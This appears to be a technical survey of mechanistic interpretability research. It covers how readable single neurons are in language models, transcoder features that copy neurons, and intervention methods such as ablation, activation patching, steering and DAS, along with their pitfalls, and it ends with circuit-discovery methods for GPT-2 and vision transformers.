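In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

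Earlier figures were far lower. In 2023, Anthropic researchers gave the median neuron in a one-layer language model a score of 0 out of 14 for interpretability. That year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and standards have all changed since then, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from the networks themselves.

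The 90 per cent figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the audit excludes it. One neuron's strongest activations concern the Titanic, but its weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines. The figure also depends on what counts as one job, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one or two. Tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. One tool listed several unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it used only the preceding text, although the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely, counting only strong activations, and found that nearer 97 per cent of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures. He thinks the exact number matters much less than why things share a neuron.

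Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). A high share of labelled neurons is also weak evidence without a comparison. Random directions in BERT seemed to have clear patterns too, so an audit should report how often random directions would pass the same test.

### What the labels leave out

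A label that correctly describes a neuron's strongest activations can still miss much of what the neuron does. Whether this matters depends on how much the network uses the weaker activations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 per cent. They conclude that neurons exert most of their influence at the extremes, above the 97th percentile of activation or below the 3rd. A small average rise could still hide larger damage on a few unusual inputs.

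Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later neurons it affected, and grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using only the description, a judge model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even the vague description "animals" would separate a dog neuron's texts from most random ones. A harder test was to remove a neuron and replace its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73 per cent as much damage as the best possible replacement of this kind.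 The descriptions are informative, but they leave something out even for strong activations, where they work best.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons look much less clear beyond their strongest activations. They measured how easily the texts that activate one unit could be distinguished from those that activate others. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on texts from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on texts from the whole range. Zimmermann and colleagues had seen a similar fall in vision models when they used photographs that activated the units less strongly.

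Neurons also missed some narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases and checked whether each candidate responded most strongly to its phrase. Transcoder features did so for 75.6 per cent of the phrases, and neurons for almost none. Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more of them, reached 20.1 per cent. Neurons had scored 0.988 out of 1 on a standard probing test of the same phrases, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem.

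Some neurons may look mixed because researchers describe what activates them and ignore what they add to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the neuron's inputs did not mention John.

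Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. They interpreted the outputs with the Jacobian lens, so they may have missed mixtures involving concepts longer than one token. Their result also does not help someone who needs to know every input that will activate a neuron.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

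If many neurons can be used as they are, the benefit of learned features is less clear. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons gave as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and used neurons directly to trace circuits.

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski reported that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. They studied 13 public transcoders for the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families of language models. They counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Neuron features were a minority of each transcoder's features but accounted for over half of all feature activations in late layers. In the late layers of the largest Gemma model, they made up 37.1 per cent of features and 82.8 per cent of activations.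 Neuron features were much rarer in early layers.

Neuron features were also more stable. The reported counts imply that 89 to 94 per cent of them, depending on dictionary size, reappeared in a transcoder trained from different random weights. For other features, the figure was about 9 per cent in the smallest dictionary and 1 per cent in the largest. Sparse dictionaries may vary so much between training runs partly because many of their features reflect the transcoder more than the network it was trained to imitate. But neurons do not account for all the stable features, because the other features were so numerous that they still made up about half of those that reappeared in the largest dictionary.

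The researchers also kept only the most active neurons in MLP blocks. This disturbed the model's predictions more than replacing the blocks with transcoders did. After they trained a linear map to correct the output, it disturbed the predictions less than transcoders did, although it still reconstructed the blocks' output less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct accurately apparently has little effect on the model's predictions.

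### Whether the labels add up

Even if every neuron were correctly labelled, researchers would still have to explain how the neurons together produce the network's behaviour. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work, and he considers the essay's public portrayal of the field unrealistic. His figure is presumably a rough impression, not a measurement. It is compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent, which is the share of poles with a recognisable job, not the share of the network's behaviour that anyone can explain.

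One obstacle is the number of neurons involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test by Tigges and colleagues to 23 open language models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

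| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Nobody could read 286,000 labels for every token, so an account of the whole model would need to summarise them. A circuit for one narrow behaviour might need far fewer neurons, because these counts are for preserving the model's predictions in general. The study measured only sparsity, and inneratom-ai plans to test next whether the neurons have clear labels.

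The same study qualifies the companion paper's result. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched the shared expert, which is active for every token. When it is included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons, compared with 7.8 per cent of those in the chosen experts. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share needed to 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. It is not yet known whether this is true of the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

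The connections between neurons are another obstacle. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position, expecting features to be compressed in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. The need for compression is also much greater in the stream. For example, a standard vision transformer has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, and all 36,864 write to a stream of only 768 numbers. She adds that VPD, a method for splitting a network's weights into parts, found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there were neurons. If she is right, Cammarata could be right about neurons even if superposition makes the connections between them hard to read.

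Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe how unrelated components could end up connected. If one component writes a vector v to the residual stream and a later component reads along a direction r, their connection has strength r · v. When the stream carries more features than it has dimensions, few feature directions are exactly at right angles, so unrelated components can have a substantial connection. With three features 120 degrees apart, a component that writes "stripes" has a connection of −0.5 to one that reads "wheels", even if no image ever contains both.

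Turner and colleagues use the term "interference weight" for a connection that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They point to earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which many connections joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Even with a perfect label for every component, someone reading a circuit directly from the weights would have to know which connections to ignore. Turner and colleagues also treated neurons as polysemantic, two months before Cammarata's essay.

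According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata agrees that his findings are not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. His team at Google DeepMind had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neuron labels can help with some of those problems without fully explaining the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

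## Changing activations to test what they do

Researchers change activations to test whether a network uses the neurons and features they have identified. Ablation, the least precise method, removes a component's contribution. Activation patching replaces the contribution with one from a chosen input. Steering and projection are more precise than either because they change only one direction in the activations.

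### Ablation

An ablation runs the network on an input x but overwrites one component's activation, a(x), with another value v:

effect = logit(x) − logit(x with a(x) replaced by v)

Researchers usually choose v in one of three ways:

- Zero ablation uses v = 0.
- Mean ablation uses v = (a(x₁) + … + a(xₙ)) / n, the average over n inputs.
- Resample ablation uses v = a(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random.

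Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for images with stripes and 6 for images without. Setting it to 0 removes the information about stripes, but may also disrupt later layers that depend on the activation never falling below 6. Setting it to the mean, which is 8 if half the images have stripes, also removes the information, but no image produces an activation of 8. Resampling replaces the activation with the unit's activation on a randomly chosen image, so the value is always one that a real image produces. However, half the draws for a striped image would be 10 and change nothing, so researchers have to average over many draws.

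Bau, Zhu and colleagues used zero ablation in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) to study VGG-16, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They switched off each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer in turn, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes. Guessing would score 50 per cent on this test. The four units that mattered most responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

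| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy (%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0 | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7 | 2.1 |

The other classes showed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on different ones, so selection alone does not explain the result. Further support came from an attack in which they altered a ski photograph imperceptibly to make the network answer "bedroom". The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and those for beds and sofas became more active.

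Bau and colleagues also altered units in a generative adversarial network, which turns random numbers into a picture. They picked the 20 units whose activity overlapped most with trees in pictures of churches. Switching them off removed 53.3 per cent of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. Almost half the tree pixels remained, so other units must also help to draw trees. An earlier study, *GAN Dissection* (2018), also tried choosing units by their measured effect on trees instead of by overlap.

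The researchers then forced 20 "door" units to a high activation at chosen places. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and their size and style suited the building. Almost none appeared in trees or the sky. The units can therefore cause a door, but only where the rest of the network is generating something that could have one.

### Activation patching

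Ablation can show that a component matters without showing what information it supplied. Activation patching narrows this down by using two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a photograph of a zebra and the same photograph with the stripes painted out. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

1. In the clean run, give the network the original photograph and save its activations.
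2. In the corrupted run, give it the altered photograph and record the output.
3. In the patched run, give it the altered photograph again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.

If LD is the zebra logit minus the horse logit, the share of the effect that the patch recovers is

recovered = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 4 on the clean photograph, −1 on the corrupted one and 2 after patching. The patch has recovered (2 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 60 per cent of the effect, and the network again classifies the image as a zebra.

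Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run. The two directions test different things. When a restored clean activation brings back the answer, everything else in the network is still corrupted, so that activation was sufficient. When a corrupted activation destroys the answer, everything else is still clean, so the network needed the original. Two heads, A and B, that both detect stripes show why the results can differ:

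| How the heads produce "zebra" | Effect recovered by restoring A | Effect lost by corrupting A |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 100% | 0% |
| Both heads are needed | 0% | 100% |
| Each head supplies half | 50% | 50% |

Corrupting activations alone would miss both heads in the first row, and restoring them alone would miss both in the second. The two photographs share an outline, legs and a background, so a restored activation is sufficient only in combination with these. Researchers can also patch single connections instead of whole components, as many circuit searches do.

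*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports patching in both directions on a vision transformer trained to count objects. One image contained a small square and a rectangle, and the other a single object. The researchers copied the square's activations from the one-object run into the two-object run. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 2 to 1, so the network needed those activations to count both objects. Another patch changed the count only in the final layers, so a failed patch in one layer is weak evidence about the others. The images contained only plain shapes, and counting in photographs may work differently.

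*Inference Dynamics* (2026) points out that patching needs a second, matched run for every intervention. It also describes a variant for images that inserts the activations of one image patch into a neutral picture to estimate what that patch contributes.

### Changing a single direction

Patching a whole component replaces everything it carries. If a feature lies along one direction, researchers can change only that. The direction v may come from a probe, a sparse autoencoder or the difference between two averages, such as the mean activation for striped images minus the mean for plain ones. If v has length 1, the feature's reading is v · h. The table applies three interventions to h = (5, 5) with v = (0.6, 0.8):

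| Intervention | Formula | New activation | New reading along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Steering with strength α = 2 | h + αv | (6.2, 6.6) | 9 |
| Patching v from an input h′ whose reading is 1 | h + (v · h′ − v · h)v | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 |
| Removal by projection | h − (v · h)v | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

Steering adds a fixed amount of a direction to an activation, however much was already there. It shows what the direction can make the network do. Lee and colleagues, for example, used it to make a model label dogs as cats. Projection removes exactly the amount present, so it tests whether the network needed the feature on that input. Elazar and colleagues used repeated projections to remove part-of-speech information from BERT's representations. But projection sets the value along the direction to 0, which can be as unnatural as an activation of 0. If the real values are always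 between 6 and 8, it makes more sense to replace each one with their average.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the direction v until patching along it changes the network's answers as a hypothesis predicts. It can find features spread across several neurons. But training selects for an effect on the output, so the direction it finds may work through a route the network does not normally use.

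### Activations the network never normally produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that patching in values from real activations can still create an activation the model would not normally produce. Suppose a layer's activations always lie within a circle of radius 1. Patching the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They also measured similar departures from normal activations in language models when they patched along mean differences, used DAS or replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions.

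A departure is often harmless, because later weights may ignore it. In other cases, it can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues constructed a network in which an activation (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) feeds three units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two possible activations, and the average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last two rows show the effect of using this direction to steer class B towards class A.

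| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering worked both times, but the first success came entirely from unit 3, which no real input activates. The second came from unit 1, which the model uses for class A. The scores alone do not show this difference.

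Grant and colleagues modified DAS to penalize altered activations that lie far from real ones with the same properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the activations closer to real ones without making the interventions less accurate. They acknowledge that the penalty reduces but does not eliminate the risk of activating a hidden route. They also recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and repeating it in different contexts, because a change that looks harmless in one context may alter the model's answer in another.

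### Later components that compensate

Removing a component can have little effect on a model's output even when the component was contributing a lot to it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so could teach it to work without them.

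Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct answer's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in several families of language models on ordinary text. The self-repair was rarely complete, its size varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes a model did better without the head.

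One cause of self-repair is the model's final rescaling step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division makes all the other contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this accounts for about 30 per cent of self-repair. Another cause is neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

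They suggest either holding the divisor fixed or avoiding zero ablation, which can change the size of the stream most. Researchers can also patch only the path between two components. For finding circuits, the problem may be less serious than it sounds, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. But researchers could easily misjudge whether a moderately important component belongs in the circuit.

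Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later components are not reacting to damage at all. They gave language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. For a component with activation a on one statement and m halfway between the pair, they describe any replacement value v as a dose:

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the value from the opposite statement. Suppose the activation is 6 for the true statement and 2 for the false one, so m = 4. Setting the activation to zero (zero ablation) then affects the two statements differently. It gives the true statement a dose of −2, which goes beyond a full swap, and the false statement a dose of +2, which strengthens the original signal.

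The researchers varied the dose and found that a later unit's contribution to the verdict followed roughly a straight line:

contribution = c + γλ

If c = 1 and γ = −3, the unit contributes −2 in the normal run and +1 at a dose of 0. It seems to compensate, but it follows the same linear rule at both doses. Of 81 later units they tested (mostly neurons), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9 per cent of each unit's range.

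This is a good reason to try several doses instead of a single deletion, but it is less convincing as a general explanation of self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one position in the text, and mainly units whose output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity. In their tests, the rescaling step explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation, but they mostly swapped activations, which doesn't necessarily shrink the stream the way a deletion does.

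### The choice of corruption, measure and position

Patching results also depend on how researchers corrupt the input. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods on sentences such as "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". One method adds random noise to the vector for the second "John", and the other replaces that word with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.

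After the replacement, the heads that copy the correct name worked normally and attended to the new answer, but noise disrupted them. On ordinary sentences they gave the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention, while with noise they gave the two names similar shares, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring an earlier group of heads recovered the whole logit difference after a replacement but only about half of it after noise. In a separate test of factual knowledge in a larger GPT-2 model, noise made the middle MLP blocks look two to five times as important as replacement did.

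The choice of measure also affects which heads are found. Some heads push the model away from the correct name, so restoring one should make the answer worse. But after a replacement, the correct name's average probability was only 0.03 and could hardly fall further. Measuring probability identified only one of two known heads of this kind, while measuring the logit difference identified both. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend using realistic replacements and the logit difference. They also suggest corrupting different words in turn, because each can reveal different heads. For images, a realistic replacement would be to swap an object for another plausible one instead of adding noise to its pixels.

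Patching methods borrowed from language models may also target the wrong tokens in models that process images. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested nine models that process images and text, using pictures that conflict with general knowledge. Patching only the last token, the usual practice in language research, left 90 to 98 per cent of answers unchanged. Patching the whole sequence gave very different results. Almost all of the effect came from the image tokens, and patching the text tokens alone changed at most 2 per cent of answers.

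This makes it harder to interpret studies such as *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), which patches the last position in both directions and counts how often the answer flips, for example from "red" to "blue" for a blue strawberry. A flip is good evidence that the component carries relevant information. If the answer stays the same, the information may still be in the image tokens.

### Patched directions that use an inactive route

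Patching a single direction has a problem of its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third unit carries the signal. The first has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is 0 for every input. If we patch from input 5 into input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch changes the output by using variation in the disconnected first unit to switch on the inactive second unit, which makes it look as though v carries the signal when only the third unit does.

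The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, which must track the order of the two names in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They used DAS to find one direction for name order in an MLP block that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and another in the residual stream. The table shows how far patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A figure above 100 per cent means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

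| Where they patched | Along the DAS direction | Without the direction's disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The two extra columns show the remedy that Makelov and colleagues propose. An MLP block in this model has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations cannot affect anything later. If the direction is genuine, removing the part of v in those dimensions should make little difference. Here, removing it eliminated most of the effect in the MLP block but little of the effect in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues found similar directions for facts, including one that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that does not seem to store it.

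Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything, because patching along that direction changed only 4.2 per cent of GPT-2's answers, compared with 74.8 per cent for the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component can matter without changing the answer, because several usually contribute. Wu and colleagues also object that the experiment on facts trained each direction on a single pair, so the directions probably would not work on other pairs.

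They mainly argue that the test can reject a genuine direction. In the copying network, patching along the third unit correctly gives 5, but after removing the disconnected part of the direction they get only 1.8. This figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did, gives 5 again. The same calculation also gives 5 for the misleading direction, so in this small network the test cannot distinguish the genuine direction from the misleading one.

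Patching the whole activation avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require splitting a direction into parts. In GPT-2, it made the MLP block's apparent effect disappear. The block could still represent name order if two opposite effects inside it normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that this happens in every MLP block with such a direction.

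## Finding circuits in vision models and transformers

Patching can show which components matter to an answer, but to describe a circuit, researchers also need to know which components feed into which others. In a convolutional network, they can read much of this from the weights. In a transformer, almost every component can affect every later one, so researchers usually test the connections to find the few that matter.

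### Reading a circuit from the weights

The best-studied circuit in a vision model detects curves in InceptionV1. It ends in ten neurons, each of which responds to curves in a different orientation. *Curve Detectors* closely examines one of these neurons, which is active in only 11 per cent of cases. One researcher labelled more than 800 images without seeing the neuron's activations. The images he labelled as complete or imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of its total activation. Many of the other images that activated it contained faint curves he had missed.

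The network builds these neurons in stages. Filters in the first layer respond to edges, the next layers combine edges into lines and small curves, and these combine into larger curves. Besides the positive weights from matching detectors along the arc, Olah and colleagues found negative weights from detectors for the opposite orientation. In a simplified version, a neuron checks five points along an arc. Each matching detector has a weight of 1, each opposing detector has a weight of −1, and the bias is −2:

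| Image | Weighted sum | After the bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| The whole arc | 5 | 3 |
| The arc with two points hidden | 3 | 1 |
| A straight line that matches the arc at one point | 1 | 0 |
| An arc that curves the other way | −5 | 0 |

The negative weights may also correct a fault in the earlier layers, where curve detectors respond weakly to curves turned 180 degrees from the ones they detect. The ten later neurons do not respond to these turned curves.

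Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, showed that the pattern of weights in the ten neurons rotates with the orientation of the curve, so an explanation of one neuron applies almost entirely to the other nine. Some deeper circuits have a similar symmetry. One circuit in InceptionV1 spans four layers and detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other. Later neurons take input from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way.

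In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account of InceptionV1's curve circuit by using the main ideas of the algorithm to build a small network by hand, without any training. Its neurons responded to artificial curves of many radii and orientations much as InceptionV1's do. The natural circuit has about 50,000 weights, and a wrong account of how they work together would probably not have produced a working detector. But the handwritten version worked less well on varied colours and textures. The test also shows only that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, and InceptionV1 could still use its many smaller, unexplained weights for something else.

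Even the weights that researchers read are slightly simplified. Many connections in InceptionV1 pass through an intermediate step with fewer channels. Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights on either side of this step to get a single grid of weights for each pair of neurons. This calculation ignores a ReLU in between.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

Weights alone reveal less about a transformer, because the input determines how much one position draws on another. The best-known early transformer circuit therefore came from interventions. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 Small chooses "Mary", the indirect object, to complete the sentence about Mary and John. They worked backwards from the output, patching the paths between components, and arrived at a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In outline, it works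 as follows:

1. Early heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Middle heads bring this information to the last word and make later heads attend less to "John".
3. Late heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

The circuit also includes heads that lower the correct name's logit, and backup heads that take over when researchers remove the usual name-copying heads. Neither has an obvious purpose in a simple algorithm for the task, so someone who guessed the algorithm in advance would probably have missed both.

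### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues did a lot of work to find a circuit for one kind of sentence. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated part of the process with ACDC (automatic circuit discovery). ACDC starts with every connection in the model and works back from the output towards the input. At each connection, it replaces the clean contribution with one from a corrupted input and measures how far the model's predictions shift. If the shift is below a threshold, it permanently removes the connection. On a task where GPT-2 Small must complete a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

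ACDC has to run the model at least once for every connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from derivatives. If u is what an earlier component adds to the input of a later component v, and L is a measure of the output, then

effect of corrupting u → v ≈ (u corrupted − u clean) · ∂L/∂v

This works well if L changes in a nearly straight line between the two values of u. Suppose instead that L rises from 0 to 1 as u goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If u is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, corrupting the connection lowers L from 1 to 0. But the slope at u = 2 is 0, so EAP estimates an effect of (0 − 2) × 0 = 0 and would discard an important connection.

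In 2024, Michael Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), which averages the slope at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. In this example, the slope is 1 for half the way and 0 for the other half, so its average is 0.5. The estimate becomes (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1, which is correct. EAP-IG needs a few more runs than EAP but far fewer than ACDC.

### Vi-CD, a search for vision transformers

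Researchers developed these methods on language models, where they can corrupt an input by swapping a word. An object in a photograph covers many patches, so there is no single token to swap. In April 2026, *Seeing Through Circuits* introduced Vi-CD (visual circuit discovery), which adapts ACDC to images. To find the circuit for "zebra", it does the following:

1. Draw the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge joins each component to every later one that reads its output from the residual stream.
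2. Take 128 photographs that the model correctly classifies as zebras. Pair each with a copy in which software has cut out the zebra and painted a plausible background in its place.
3. Run the model on both versions and save what every component adds to the residual stream.
4. Start with every edge in the circuit. Switch one edge to its value from the painted-out image and measure the change in the zebra logit.
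5. If the change is below a threshold, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the other edges, then measure how accurately the remaining circuit classifies the photographs.

In step 4, the input to a component v is

input to v = Σ [iᵤ rᵤ(x) + (1 − iᵤ) rᵤ(x̃)]

The sum runs over all earlier components u. The photograph is x, the painted-out copy is x̃, and rᵤ is what u adds to the residual stream. The switch iᵤ is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. The table gives an example with single numbers in place of vectors:

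| Source of the input | Zebra photograph | Zebra painted out | Circuit with only head A's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Head B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| MLP block | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total input to v | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Head A's edge alone restores most of the input, so Vi-CD might delete the other two. Head B contributes the same amount for both images, perhaps because it responds to the grass, so v still receives its 2 units after the edge is deleted. The researchers chose this design so that circuits would describe how the model recognises the object and not its background. However, a Vi-CD circuit always runs alongside the deleted edges, which still carry everything the model computes from the background. A model that relied heavily on grass to recognise zebras could therefore have a small, accurate "zebra" circuit that didn't reveal this reliance.

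Vi-CD also simplifies the graph by having all the heads in a layer share one incoming node, although each head keeps its own outgoing edges. For a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, such as ViT-B, this reduces the number of edges from 11,611 to 2,041. As a result, a circuit can show which head sent information to a layer, but not which head in that layer used it.

### How small and how stable the circuits are

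The researchers tested Vi-CD on ViT-B, a vision transformer trained on labelled images, and on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. On ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits kept near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10 per cent of the edges, or roughly 200. They were about ten times sparser than EAP-IG circuits of similar accuracy. EAP did little better than deleting edges at random, and giving EAP-IG more steps hardly helped. Vi-CD probably does better because it measures the effect of each deletion after making the earlier ones, whereas the gradient methods estimate all the effects in advance. But Vi-CD is much slower, because it has to patch every edge at least once.

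These accuracy figures are easier to achieve than they seem. The researchers set each class's deletion threshold to keep more than 80 per cent of performance, and they measured accuracy only on images of the target class. A circuit that raised the zebra logit for every image would get a perfect score on zebras. A better test is whether circuits can distinguish classes. When the researchers merged the circuits for two classes, the combined circuit could tell the classes apart without further training. They also searched directly for circuits that separate two classes, and these reused many of the same edges.

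Similar classes had similar circuits. The circuit for one breed of corgi overlapped much more with the circuit for the other breed than with the circuit for revolvers. The revolver circuit was closest to the circuits for rifles. The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

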